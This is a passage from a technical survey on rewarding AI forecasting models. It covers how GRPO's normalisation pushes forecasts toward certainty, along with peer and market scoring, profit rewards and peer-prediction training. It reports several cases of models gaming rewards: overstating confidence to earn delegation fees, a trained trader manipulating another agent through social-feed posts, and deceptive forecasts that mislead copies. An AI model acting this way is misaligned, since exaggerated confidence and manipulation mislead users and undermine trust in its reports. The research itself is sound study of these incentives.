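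An evaluator who cares mainly about what happens when a flood comes has another option that still rewards honest forecasts. Allen and colleagues describe an outcome-weighted score that first converts each forecast into a conditional one. Applied to timing, it would score the forecast of when the flood comes, given that it comes within the week, and would count only if the flood comes in that week. A forecaster who gave the flood a 1% chance could then score as well as one who gave it 99%, so the evaluator needs to add a separate score for whether the flood happens.

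Taggart and colleagues prove that an evaluator with a fixed horizon can reward honest forecasts of the median time, or of any other percentile, up to that horizon. No score can do this for the mean. Suppose the horizon is 90 days, and one forecaster expects the event on day 10 or day 100 with equal probability, while another expects it on day 10 or day 160 with equal probability. Their mean times are 55 and 85 days, but nothing that happens in the first 90 days can show which of them is right.

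## Reinforcement learning that compares a model's answers with each other

A developer can reward forecasts with a strictly proper score, given at a fixed date, and still train a model to exaggerate. The training algorithm first converts each reward into an advantage, which can change which report does best. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics, subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction doesn't change which report does best, but the division again gives scores a weight that depends on the outcome.

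### One question and four answers

Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance, and the model answers the same question four times with 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the negative Brier scores are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01. GRPO subtracts their average, −0.075, and divides the results by their standard deviation, 0.057. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are −0.36, −0.49, −0.64 and −0.81, with an average of −0.575 and a standard deviation of 0.168. The resulting advantages change how likely the model is to repeat each answer, including the reasoning before the number.

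The table shows the advantages before and after the division. The averages assume that the event happens 70% of the time.

| Forecast | Yes, before division | No, before division | Average before division | Yes, after division | No, after division | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 |
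| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 |

Before the division, the honest 70% forecast has the highest average advantage. After it, the 90% forecast does, and training slightly discourages the honest answer. Under the Brier score, the 90% forecast loses 3.6 times as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right. The division reduces that ratio to 1.2, so the losses no longer outweigh the gains for a forecast that is right 70% of the time.

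### Why subtracting the average is harmless

Subtracting the group's average score from each answer's score in effect gives that answer a peer score against the model's other answers. If the event happens, the 60% forecast scores 0.113 less than the average of the other three. Its advantage is three-quarters of that difference, −0.085, because the group's average includes its own score.

The other answers don't depend on this one, so their scores cannot affect which report is best. Ye and colleagues prove that, with G answers in the group, subtracting the average multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged. The subtraction is useful because negated Brier scores are never above zero. Without it, training would lower the probability of every sampled answer, and the model would learn only from differences in how much each was lowered.

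An unbiased update can still be very noisy, because each question has only one random outcome. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, training on these outcomes gave an average accuracy of about 0.65 after 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.025 between runs. Training on the true probabilities did about four standard deviations better.

Some models can avoid part of this noise. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to each listed option without writing any text. A developer could train it by sampling an option and giving a reward of 1 − p if it is right and −p if it is wrong, where p is the option's stated probability. The expected update is then exactly half the update from the Brier score itself. When the right answer is known, Antunes and colleagues train directly on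 proper scores, which reaches the same optimum without the sampling noise. A model that reasons in words before forecasting still has to sample its reasoning, so its developers need something like the group comparison.

### Two experiments on the division

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested the division directly. Its first experiment simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of Yes answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A minimal stand-in for a language model chose a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category. The reward was the log score of a single random outcome, so the model had no direct access to the true rates.

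In the second experiment they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of a biological experiment. Replogle and colleagues had turned down the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time, and measured the effects. The model estimated how likely it was that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. It answered each question four times per round of training. The test used genes that were not in the training data.

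Bereket and Leskovec compared standard GRPO with three alternatives. The first was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The second, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of only the other answers from each answer's reward. The third, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a random question that resolved Yes received a higher forecast than a random question that resolved No.

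| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Ranking score, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Ranking score, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the simulated questions, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up giving the lowest available forecast for every category with a true rate below 50%, and the highest for every category above 50%. This accounts for almost all of its calibration error. True rates spread evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, so forecasting 99% for all of them is too high by 24 percentage points on average.

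All four methods were about equally accurate at identifying whether Yes or No was more likely, at 75% on the simulated questions and 67% to 68% on the genes. A developer who tracked only this kind of accuracy would have missed the problem. It was visible in the reward on held-out questions, which began to fall early in the gene experiment under standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts would end up, so the 0.292 comes from a later stage of training than a careful developer would probably have reached.

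They also ruled out clipping as the cause of standard GRPO's calibration error. GRPO and PPO limit, or "clip", how far several updates on one batch of answers can move the model, which introduces a separate bias. In the simulation, even very strict clipping left standard GRPO's error at 0.239 and the alternatives' errors below 0.01.

### Why the forecasts run to certainty

The result follows from the formula for outcome-dependent weights. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation weights a Yes outcome by 1/σ₁ and a No outcome by 1/σ₀, so the ratio of the Yes weight to the No weight is σ₀/σ₁.

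Now suppose the model's forecasts cluster around some probability m. Over a narrow range, a score changes almost in a straight line, so the standard deviation of the rewards is the spread of the forecasts times the steepness of the score at m. For the log score, the steepness is 1/m if the event happens and 1/(1 − m) if it doesn't. For the Brier score, it is 2(1 − m) and 2m. Both give the same ratio:

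$$\frac{w_1}{w_0}=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\approx\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The ratio is the same for every smooth proper rule. An appendix by Damani and colleagues gives the steepness of any such rule as (1 − m)ω(m) for a Yes and mω(m) for a No, where ω is a function that differs between rules but cancels in the ratio.

If the honest probability is q, the best report r therefore satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\approx\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

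If a model has correctly learned to forecast 70%, its forecast has odds of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the forecasts move to 84%, the weights change too, and the best report becomes 93%, then 97%. Each round multiplies the odds by another 7/3, so the forecasts stop rising only at the highest number the model can give. When the true probability is below 50%, the forecasts fall towards zero in the same way.

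When q is 50%, the best report matches the existing forecasts, so training would not, on average, correct a model that forecasts 80% for a fair coin.

If the event happens, dividing by the standard deviation turns each advantage into the number of standard deviations by which that forecast lies above m, and if it doesn't happen, the sign flips. An improper score equal to the probability placed on the correct outcome would produce the same advantages, so the shape of the proper rule has been lost.

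The derivation assumes that the forecasts lie close together and that the group is large enough for its standard deviation to be predictable. It also treats the weights as fixed during each step, although they shift as the model changes, so 84% indicates the direction in which training pushes the forecast, not the value at which it would settle. Ye and colleagues add that the derivation holds the evidence constant, whereas a model that does its own searches may find different evidence for each answer.

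The approximation works well even for the scattered forecasts in the first table. They average 75%, which implies a weight ratio of 3, and the actual ratio is 2.96. It fails when the forecasts spread evenly over the whole range from 0 to 1, because σ₁ and σ₀ are then equal and dividing by them introduces no bias. Bereket and Leskovec confirmed this in calculations with a true probability of 70%. The bias was negligible for evenly spread forecasts, appeared when they clustered around 70%, and grew as they became overconfident. The calculations gave a similar pattern for the Brier score, although both of their training experiments used the log score.

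With only two answers per question, no approximation is needed. GRPO always gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their scores are, so training becomes a contest between the two. If the event is 70% likely, the higher of two forecasts wins 70% of the time, and training keeps pushing the forecasts up toward 100%.

### Questions with more than two outcomes

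Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes, such as which of five candidates will win. Each outcome's weight is again one divided by the standard deviation of the rewards the group would receive if that outcome occurred. With several outcomes, the distortion is no longer always overconfidence.

Suppose three candidates have chances of winning of 50%, 30% and 20%. Half of the model's answers give them 60%, 21% and 19%, and the other half 40%, 39% and 21%. The answers nearly agree only about the third candidate, so under the log score their rewards vary least if that candidate wins. That outcome therefore gets by far the largest weight, and the best report is about 33%, 13% and 54%, which ranks the least likely candidate first.

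In practice, Ye and colleagues found ordinary overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on Polymarket questions, most of which had more than two possible outcomes. They trained it with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score. The Brier scores below sum the squared errors over all outcomes, so they can range from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Invalid answers with the division | Invalid answers without it |
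|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

The division made the forecasts worse by about 0.09 under both rewards. With the Brier reward, roughly half of that gap comes from invalid answers, which automatically received the worst possible score. With the log reward, invalid answers were about equally rare in both versions, so nearly all of the gap comes from worse probabilities. The model's top choice was right about equally often with and without the division, as in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

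### Why developers divide at all

The division has little effect in mathematics, for which Shao and colleagues designed GRPO. A sum has one right answer, so only one outcome is possible, q in the formula is 0 or 1, and weighting cannot change it. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs (2026)* reports an experiment on school mathematics problems with a model of about one billion parameters. A variant without the division, which also dropped GRPO's adjustment for the length of answers, reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The difference was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

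*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations (2025)* concludes more generally that the division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together, because it magnifies the noise. That analysis assumes that each answer's reward has its own random error. But in forecasting, one outcome decides all the rewards in a group, so their errors are not independent. The main harm comes from the different weights on Yes and No, and a larger group would not remove it.

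Forecasting researchers dropped the division before anyone had published this explanation. In May 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions, using four answers to each question. They argued that the division shrinks the rare large penalties that a model needs to learn calibration. Without the division, the model made far fewer extreme forecasts, but some of its answers began to switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text.

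They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned prediction of the reward without dividing. After training on about 110,000 questions, most of them machine-written, the average of seven ReMax forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190 and a calibration error of 0.062. GRPO without the division was about as good, at 0.192 and 0.054. The untrained model had scored 0.215 and 0.089. Damani and colleagues followed this example and left out the division when they trained a model to state its confidence, so their good calibration results do not show that standard GRPO would have worked.

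A developer who wants updates of a convenient size can divide by a constant instead. Dividing by the standard deviation of a large batch of different questions should also be nearly harmless, because one question's outcome would hardly change that standard deviation. Implementations of GRPO already add a tiny number, such as 0.000001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Ye and colleagues' formula implies that making this number large would restore the honest target, since the difference between σ₁ and σ₀ would be negligible by comparison.

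### When answers affect each other's rewards

Subtracting the average is harmless only if each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards that break this condition, such as a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. An unusual answer earns a bonus but also raises the other answers' bonuses, and subtracting the average penalizes it for the second effect. With two answers, the bonus is the same for both and cancels. With four answers, the bonus keeps a third of its proper weight, and with eight it keeps three-sevenths.

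Gao and colleagues tested this by training a model to reproduce how people in different countries answer opinion surveys. They used two answers per question and left out the division. Under GRPO, the model learned to give the majority's answer nearly every time, and its squared error against the human responses rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group's total reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

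A developer training a forecasting model could make the same mistake by giving every answer the score of the group's average forecast, hoping to train a model whose samples combine well. All the answers would then get the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. A similar question arises when the reward depends on other models' forecasts.

### Five proper rules compared

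Without the division, the choice of proper rule matters because the update keeps the rule's shape. Turtel and colleagues compared five rules in 2026 by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events and testing it on 965 others. They subtracted the group's average without dividing, and left out a common penalty for moving away from the original model because it would trade off forecast quality against similarity to that model's behavior.

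Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector of both probabilities. The other two rules come from a family that lets the designer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) those near 50%.

| Reward in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Ranking score | Average answer length in tokens |
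|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five rules improved the Brier score. Beta(8,8) helped least, and its shape may explain why. The expected loss from a small misreport is proportional to the function ω at the honest probability. Under Beta(8,8), ω is almost 1,300 times smaller at 10% than at 50%, so training gave little incentive to correct low forecasts. Those forecasts mattered in this test because only 28.5% of the events happened. The Brier score penalises a small error equally at every probability, and the log score penalises it 2.8 times as much at 10% as at 50%.

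Because the main comparison used only one training run per rule, Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each. The Brier-trained model's advantages in the table disappeared. Both sets of runs had an average ranking score of 0.7395, and the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The log-trained models also had a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), but their individual errors ranged from 0.031 to 0.063, and the worst was no better than those of the best Brier-trained runs.

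One difference persisted across the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the useful information in the forecasts from random variation. The Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information, while the log-trained models' forecasts were less noisy and less biased. This could matter when choosing between them, because averaging several answers reduces noise but cannot add missing information. All the runs used the same settings, which may suit some rules better than others, and a different model or set of questions could change how the rules rank.

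Practical details can also make a proper rule slightly improper. The log score has no lower limit, so Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when calculating the score. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 0.05% chance then does best by reporting zero, because the penalty if it happens is the same and the reward if it doesn't is slightly higher. The gain is tiny, and the Brier score needs no such limit.

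These effects are small compared with the effect of the division, which raised the calibration error from 0.036 to 0.292 in the gene experiment. A proper reward therefore does not guarantee calibrated forecasts if the update rule reshapes it. Developers can test for this before an expensive training run by simulating events with known probabilities, as Bereket and Leskovec did, and checking whether forecasts for events with a 70% probability settle at 70%.

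## AI forecasters rewarded against rivals, crowds and markets

A model trained on its own answers has no rivals outside its group, but when developers score AI forecasters against other agents or a market price, the incentive problems of human contests can return. In FutureSim, Goel and colleagues replay three months of news to AI agents. We can examine its scoring rule and compare it with some of the agents' behaviour.

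### The FutureSim score

The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions that resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. Goel and colleagues generated the questions from Al Jazeera articles. On each simulated day, an agent can search the news published so far, revise its forecasts and move on to the next day. The questions have no fixed options, so the agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability.

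The daily score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the answers the agent named and the true answer. A forecast made with certainty earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and making no forecast earns 0. The score is proper, and an honest, calibrated agent has an expected score equal to the sum of its squared probabilities, which is never negative. Yet all the models except OpenAI's GPT 5.5 began with negative average scores. Their probabilities were too high for the evidence they had, although nobody had trained them on this score.

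The score gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions, since an honest 10% guess earns only 0.01 on average. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports this problem in a model trained on the Brier score alone, which answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a separate reward for correct answers gave better results. Because that reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, honest confidence remains optimal.

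When several agents compete, FutureSim turns the daily score into a peer score. If B is an agent's daily score and B̄ is the average for the other agents with a forecast standing that day, then

$$\text{time-weighted peer score}=100\sum_{q}\frac{1}{D_q}\sum_{t=1}^{D_q}\big(B_{q,t}-\bar B_{q,t}\big),$$

where D_q is the number of days that question q stays open. The subtraction is harmless as long as rivals don't react to the agent's forecast. The division by D_q is harmless only if D_q doesn't depend on the answer.

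FutureSim meets this second condition by giving each question a resolution date that the agents can see from the start. Every day's weight is therefore fixed, and honesty is optimal both for an agent that updates daily and for one that forecasts once and never returns. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days, until Goel and colleagues added instructions to update.

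The same formula would fail on questions that close as soon as the event happens, because early forecasts would again count for more.

Fixing the dates also gave agents a hint. Goel and colleagues set each date to the earliest day on which public evidence settled the answer, which they could know only afterwards. An agent that sees "6 March" beside a question about who will be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister can infer that the answer will be settled by then. An agent can use this hint and still report its forecast honestly, but live questions don't include it.

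### Three copies that could see their average

Goel and colleagues also ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together. They told each copy in its prompt that it was competing with two other agents and had to be more accurate than the group average to earn a positive score. From the second day, each copy could see the average of all three forecasts. Over the simulation, the copies' forecasts moved towards that average, whereas forecasts from copies running alone drifted apart.

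Goel and colleagues present this as surprising, because they expect a peer score to encourage forecasts that differ from the crowd's. But a peer score rewards accuracy, and being different helps only when the crowd is wrong. Another forecaster's probability is evidence, so an honest agent should often move towards it. Moving to the rivals' average is also safe, because a copied average always scores at least as well as the average rival. (The displayed average included the agent's own forecast, but an agent could subtract it.)

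The drift is therefore not evidence of misreporting. It also cannot show how the peer score affects behaviour, because the copies only read about the score in a prompt and were not trained on it. The comparison runs lacked both the visible average and the talk of competition, so either could have caused the difference. Showing agents the average without mentioning a peer score would help to separate these possible causes, as would testing a second model.

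Anchoring alone could also explain the result. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues made several models start from the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. The agents could see that these forecasts were earning negative scores, but none brought the average score back up to zero by the end. By contrast, the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information.

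Even agents that ignore each other may make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents trade on each question in a simulated market. They were all right or all wrong much more often than ten independent agents with the same 44% error rate would have been. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, ten agents provide only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

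### Training copies against each other

A developer could use the peer score as the training reward, with copies of the same model as the rivals. The copies' peer scores on a question add up to zero whatever they report, so whether the model learns anything depends on how the training program assigns credit.

If the program credits each answer with its own score, the comparison is the same as GRPO's subtraction of the group's average, and honesty stays optimal. If it credits every copy with the group's total, which is zero, the model learns nothing.

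The way training assigns credit also matters when copies of a model can see each other's earlier forecasts. A false forecast on Monday might mislead the other copies on Tuesday, and training can favour this deception if it credits Monday's forecast with Tuesday's peer score. Crediting each forecast only with the score it earns before the other copies see it removes that incentive.

This separation has a drawback even without rivals. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues trained one model to forecast each event on several dates and rewarded every forecast with its own Brier score. One version could keep a notebook between dates, but earned no direct credit for notes that helped its later forecasts. It did no better than the version without a notebook, with Brier scores of 0.630 and 0.626 on a scale from 0 to 2. Ye and colleagues call the missing credit a plausible reason.

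### Keeping the best of many models

A developer who trains every model on a proper score but then selects the one that tops a leaderboard is still running a tournament. Paleka and colleagues point out that people are likely to keep using the forecasters that perform best. As in human contests, a model that exaggerates its forecasts can, with luck, beat an honest model that is more accurate on average, especially on a short test.

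Choosing a model this way once, after training, cannot change what that model learned. The choice becomes a training incentive if the developer builds the next generation from the winner or trains new models on its answers. Repeating this process would favour whatever kind of exaggeration keeps winning.

*JockeyBench* (2026), in which AI agents bet on horse races, shows that a developer who selects the most profitable agent can end up with a poor forecaster. Of six completed runs with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only one made a profit, of 1,470 yen. The others lost an average of 47,568 yen. The profitable run won 13 of its 144 bets, and its three largest winning tickets supplied 55% of its gross payouts. It had given its chosen bets an average 17.9% chance of winning, about twice the actual rate of 9.0%. Four of the five losing runs had better Brier scores.

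### Scoring against a market price

Forecasters can also be scored against a market price instead of against rivals. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a forecast's log score and subtracts the log score of the Polymarket price on the same date. The forecaster can't change a historical price, so subtracting its score leaves honest reporting optimal. All 12 models tested did worse than the market. The best had a Brier score of 0.546, against 0.498 for market prices.

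The choice of questions and dates can bring back outcome-dependent weighting even when the score is sound. Forecast-Dojo leaves out events if the outcome that occurred was already priced as nearly certain. If 100 favourites each trade at 97% and 97 of them win, a filter that drops the winners leaves only the three upsets. A model trained on such a set would learn to bet against near-certain favourites. This problem should affect only questions with very lopsided prices, and a filter based on price alone would avoid it.

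The schedule of forecast dates raises a similar problem. The number of dates is roughly the square root of the number of available days, and the dates are spread over the time the question actually stays open. Suppose a question has 16 available days if the event happens and 100 if it doesn't. It gets four forecasts if the event happens and ten if it doesn't, and on average only 1.6 of those ten fall in the first 16 days. Early forecasts therefore count 2.5 times as much when the event happens, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 22%.

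AlphaBet's proof that honest reporting is optimal defines the honest probability as the chance of an outcome given that the question appears on that date. Because AlphaBet's training questions come from Forecast-Dojo, this probability can differ from the one a live user needs. In the example, it is 22% in the training set, but somebody asking the question live needs a forecast of 10%. The effect on the trained model may be small, since many Polymarket questions have fixed dates.

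AlphaBet's training on several dates per event lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's forecasts were better by about 0.06. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those the trained model had found improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which forecaster read them. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the step where misreporting would occur.

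### Rewarding profit

The incentive created by rewarding profit depends on how a forecast is turned into a bet. In the table, the forecaster believes the probability is 80% and the market price is 60%. The Kelly stake is the share of wealth to bet that would maximise the expected logarithm of wealth if the reported probability were correct.

| Reward | Best report |
|---|---|
| Score minus the market's score | 80% |
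| Profit from a fixed stake on whichever side the forecast favours | Anything above 60% |
| Profit when the number of shares is proportional to the gap between report and price | 100% |
| Logarithm of wealth, with the full Kelly stake | 80% |
| Logarithm of wealth, with half the Kelly stake | 100% |
| Wealth itself, with the full Kelly stake | 100% |
| Brier score, with an equal penalty for squared distance from the price | 70% |

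*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the fixed stake to calculate a model's average return. Forecasts of 61% and 99% lead to the same bet, so this measure cannot detect exaggeration that stays on the same side of the price.

When the number of shares grows with the gap, the expected profit at a fixed price is proportional to (p − m)(q − m), where p is the report, q the belief and m the price. This is a straight line in p, so the most extreme report is best. A market in which buying raises the price corrects the problem. If the price climbs steadily from m to p as the forecaster buys p − m shares, the profit is

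$$(p-m)(x-m)-\tfrac12(p-m)^2=\tfrac12\big[(m-x)^2-(p-x)^2\big],$$

which is half the difference between the market's Brier score and the forecaster's. Honest reporting is then optimal again.

With the full Kelly stake, wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The logarithm of this multiplier is the forecaster's log score minus the market's. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents bet against bookmakers' odds, uses the change in log wealth as its reward. Kelly betting is risky in practice, and *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) notes that returns vary widely because the method treats a forecaster's disagreement with the market as a real advantage.

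A cautious developer might halve the stakes, but this would undo the incentive to report honestly. Half the Kelly stake is the full Kelly stake for someone whose belief is midway between the report and the market price. If the price is 60%, a forecaster that believes 80% has to report 100% to place the bet that suits its belief.

The last row of the table has a different aim. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to beat the market, and recommends using prices alongside outcomes. Prices are less noisy than single outcomes, so they may speed up learning. But if the market price is 60%, a penalty for disagreeing with it also pulls an honest forecast of 80% towards 60%, even when the model has found something the market missed.

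Profit and accuracy can also rank forecasters differently. Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets on Polymarket questions for the models they trained in 2025. Their two best models made $52 on $433 of bets and $54 on $428 of bets, but neither had a better Brier score than the market. A forecaster can make money by correctly judging whether the price is too high or too low, even if its own probabilities are further off than the price.

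### Direct evidence from AI models

Few studies have trained language models on trading profit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) does so in simulated trading over long periods, with a reward based on the logarithm of wealth. That reward has no lower limit, so one ruined attempt in a group of 16 could dominate an update. *Avalon-M1* therefore limits how negative an advantage can become, to −3.87 before a final rescaling. This makes training more stable but weakens the penalty for ruin that deters overbetting. For example, the reward (W^β − 1)/β, where W is the factor by which wealth grows and β is 0.2582, has the same lower limit and would move the best report for the forecaster in the table from 80% to 85%.

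An AI rewarded for profit can also gain from deception that involves no probabilities. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated market in which a trader trained by reinforcement learning controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. The trader learned to manipulate another trader who followed the feed's mood, which raised its own profit by about 50%. This resembles the false poll that moved a real prediction market, except that here the trader learned the strategy through training.

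No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a forecasting model on contest rank or on a bonus for early forecasts. None appears to have told models that only the winner would be paid and then measured how their probabilities changed. Predictions that such rewards would lead models to exaggerate are based on theory, human contests and related experiments.

The most relevant of those experiments is *The Confidence Game* (2026), because the experimenters told a language model its true chance of getting each task right, which removes the usual doubt about what a model believes. The model then chose what confidence to signal and earned a fee when a user delegated the task to it. In 75 of 100 settings, it signalled high confidence at least half the time when its chance was low. In the settings where theory predicted that it would always do so, it did so 72% of the time. The experiment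 shows that a prompted model will overstate its confidence for gain, but it does not show how much a tournament would distort forecasts, because the reward was a fee for being chosen rather than a score.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that models boasted more and became more aggressive when told they were competing in a debate. Without that instruction, they boasted only a little. Play-money stakes had a weaker effect in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025). Models that bet on their predictions were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% for models that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

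### Rewards when no outcome is available

Waiting for outcomes is slow, and some questions never resolve clearly. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains a model on questions that are still open, so that it cannot find the answers online. A second model scores each part of its work against a rubric. The second model can detect careful research but cannot check whether 70% was the right probability. Two other 2026 projects tried to reward honesty by comparing answers with each other.

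*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores models using peer prediction, a method from economics. Several models answer a question. An "expert" model, which can be much weaker than they are, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer was shown receives the increase in log probability as its score.

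Suppose Yes and No are equally likely, and each model has independent evidence that is right 80% of the time. Two honest answers then agree 68% of the time. An answer that matches the other model's scores ln(0.68/0.5) = +0.31, and one that doesn't scores ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45. If the other models are honest, an honest model averages +0.07, a model that answers at random averages −0.07, and one that always states the opposite of its evidence averages −0.21.

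If all the models state the opposite, however, their answers still agree 68% of the time and they all score +0.07. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium scores higher, but another may score the same. The proof assumes that the models and experts share prior beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty is approximately optimal if the pool is large and diverse. Copies of one model meet the assumption of shared beliefs more easily than that of a large, diverse pool, and a mistake they all share doesn't lower their scores.

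In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, then trained it to prefer the answers that scored better. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. Asking a weak model to judge the answers directly worked less well, and the judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

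Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004. A model answers the same true-or-false question many times. Each response gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will answer "true". The reward has two parts:

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share giving this answer}}{\text{predicted share}}\;+\;\text{a log score for the prediction}.$$

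The predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. If 70% answer "true" when everybody predicted 60%, those who answered "true" gain 0.154 from the first part and those who answered "false" lose 0.288. The second part subtracts 0.022 from everyone's reward because the predictions were slightly wrong, and the rewards across the group add up to zero. The method rewards honesty because someone who holds an opinion has reason to think it is more common than others will predict.

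Mytsyk and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to adopt a user's stated view. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under user pressure from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%, about as much as when they trained it on the correct answers. The rewards within each group sum to zero, so the result also confirms that copies of one model can learn from a zero-sum score when each answer gets its own reward.

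The theory treats the responses as separate agents with private evidence and shared prior beliefs, each trying to maximise its own score. It also assumes a very large group. It rewards a model for reporting its own belief, so a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer has no reason to change it. Neither project tested probabilities for future events, where there may be no settled belief for a group of answers to reveal.

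Mytsyk and colleagues also compared four mechanisms of this family. Honest answering is an equilibrium under all of them, but only two reduced sycophancy. Those two give larger rewards for rarer answers, which they conjecture caused the improvement. That conjecture remains uncertain because they tested only four mechanisms on one dataset, but the proof that honesty was an equilibrium was not enough to predict which rewards would produce it in training.
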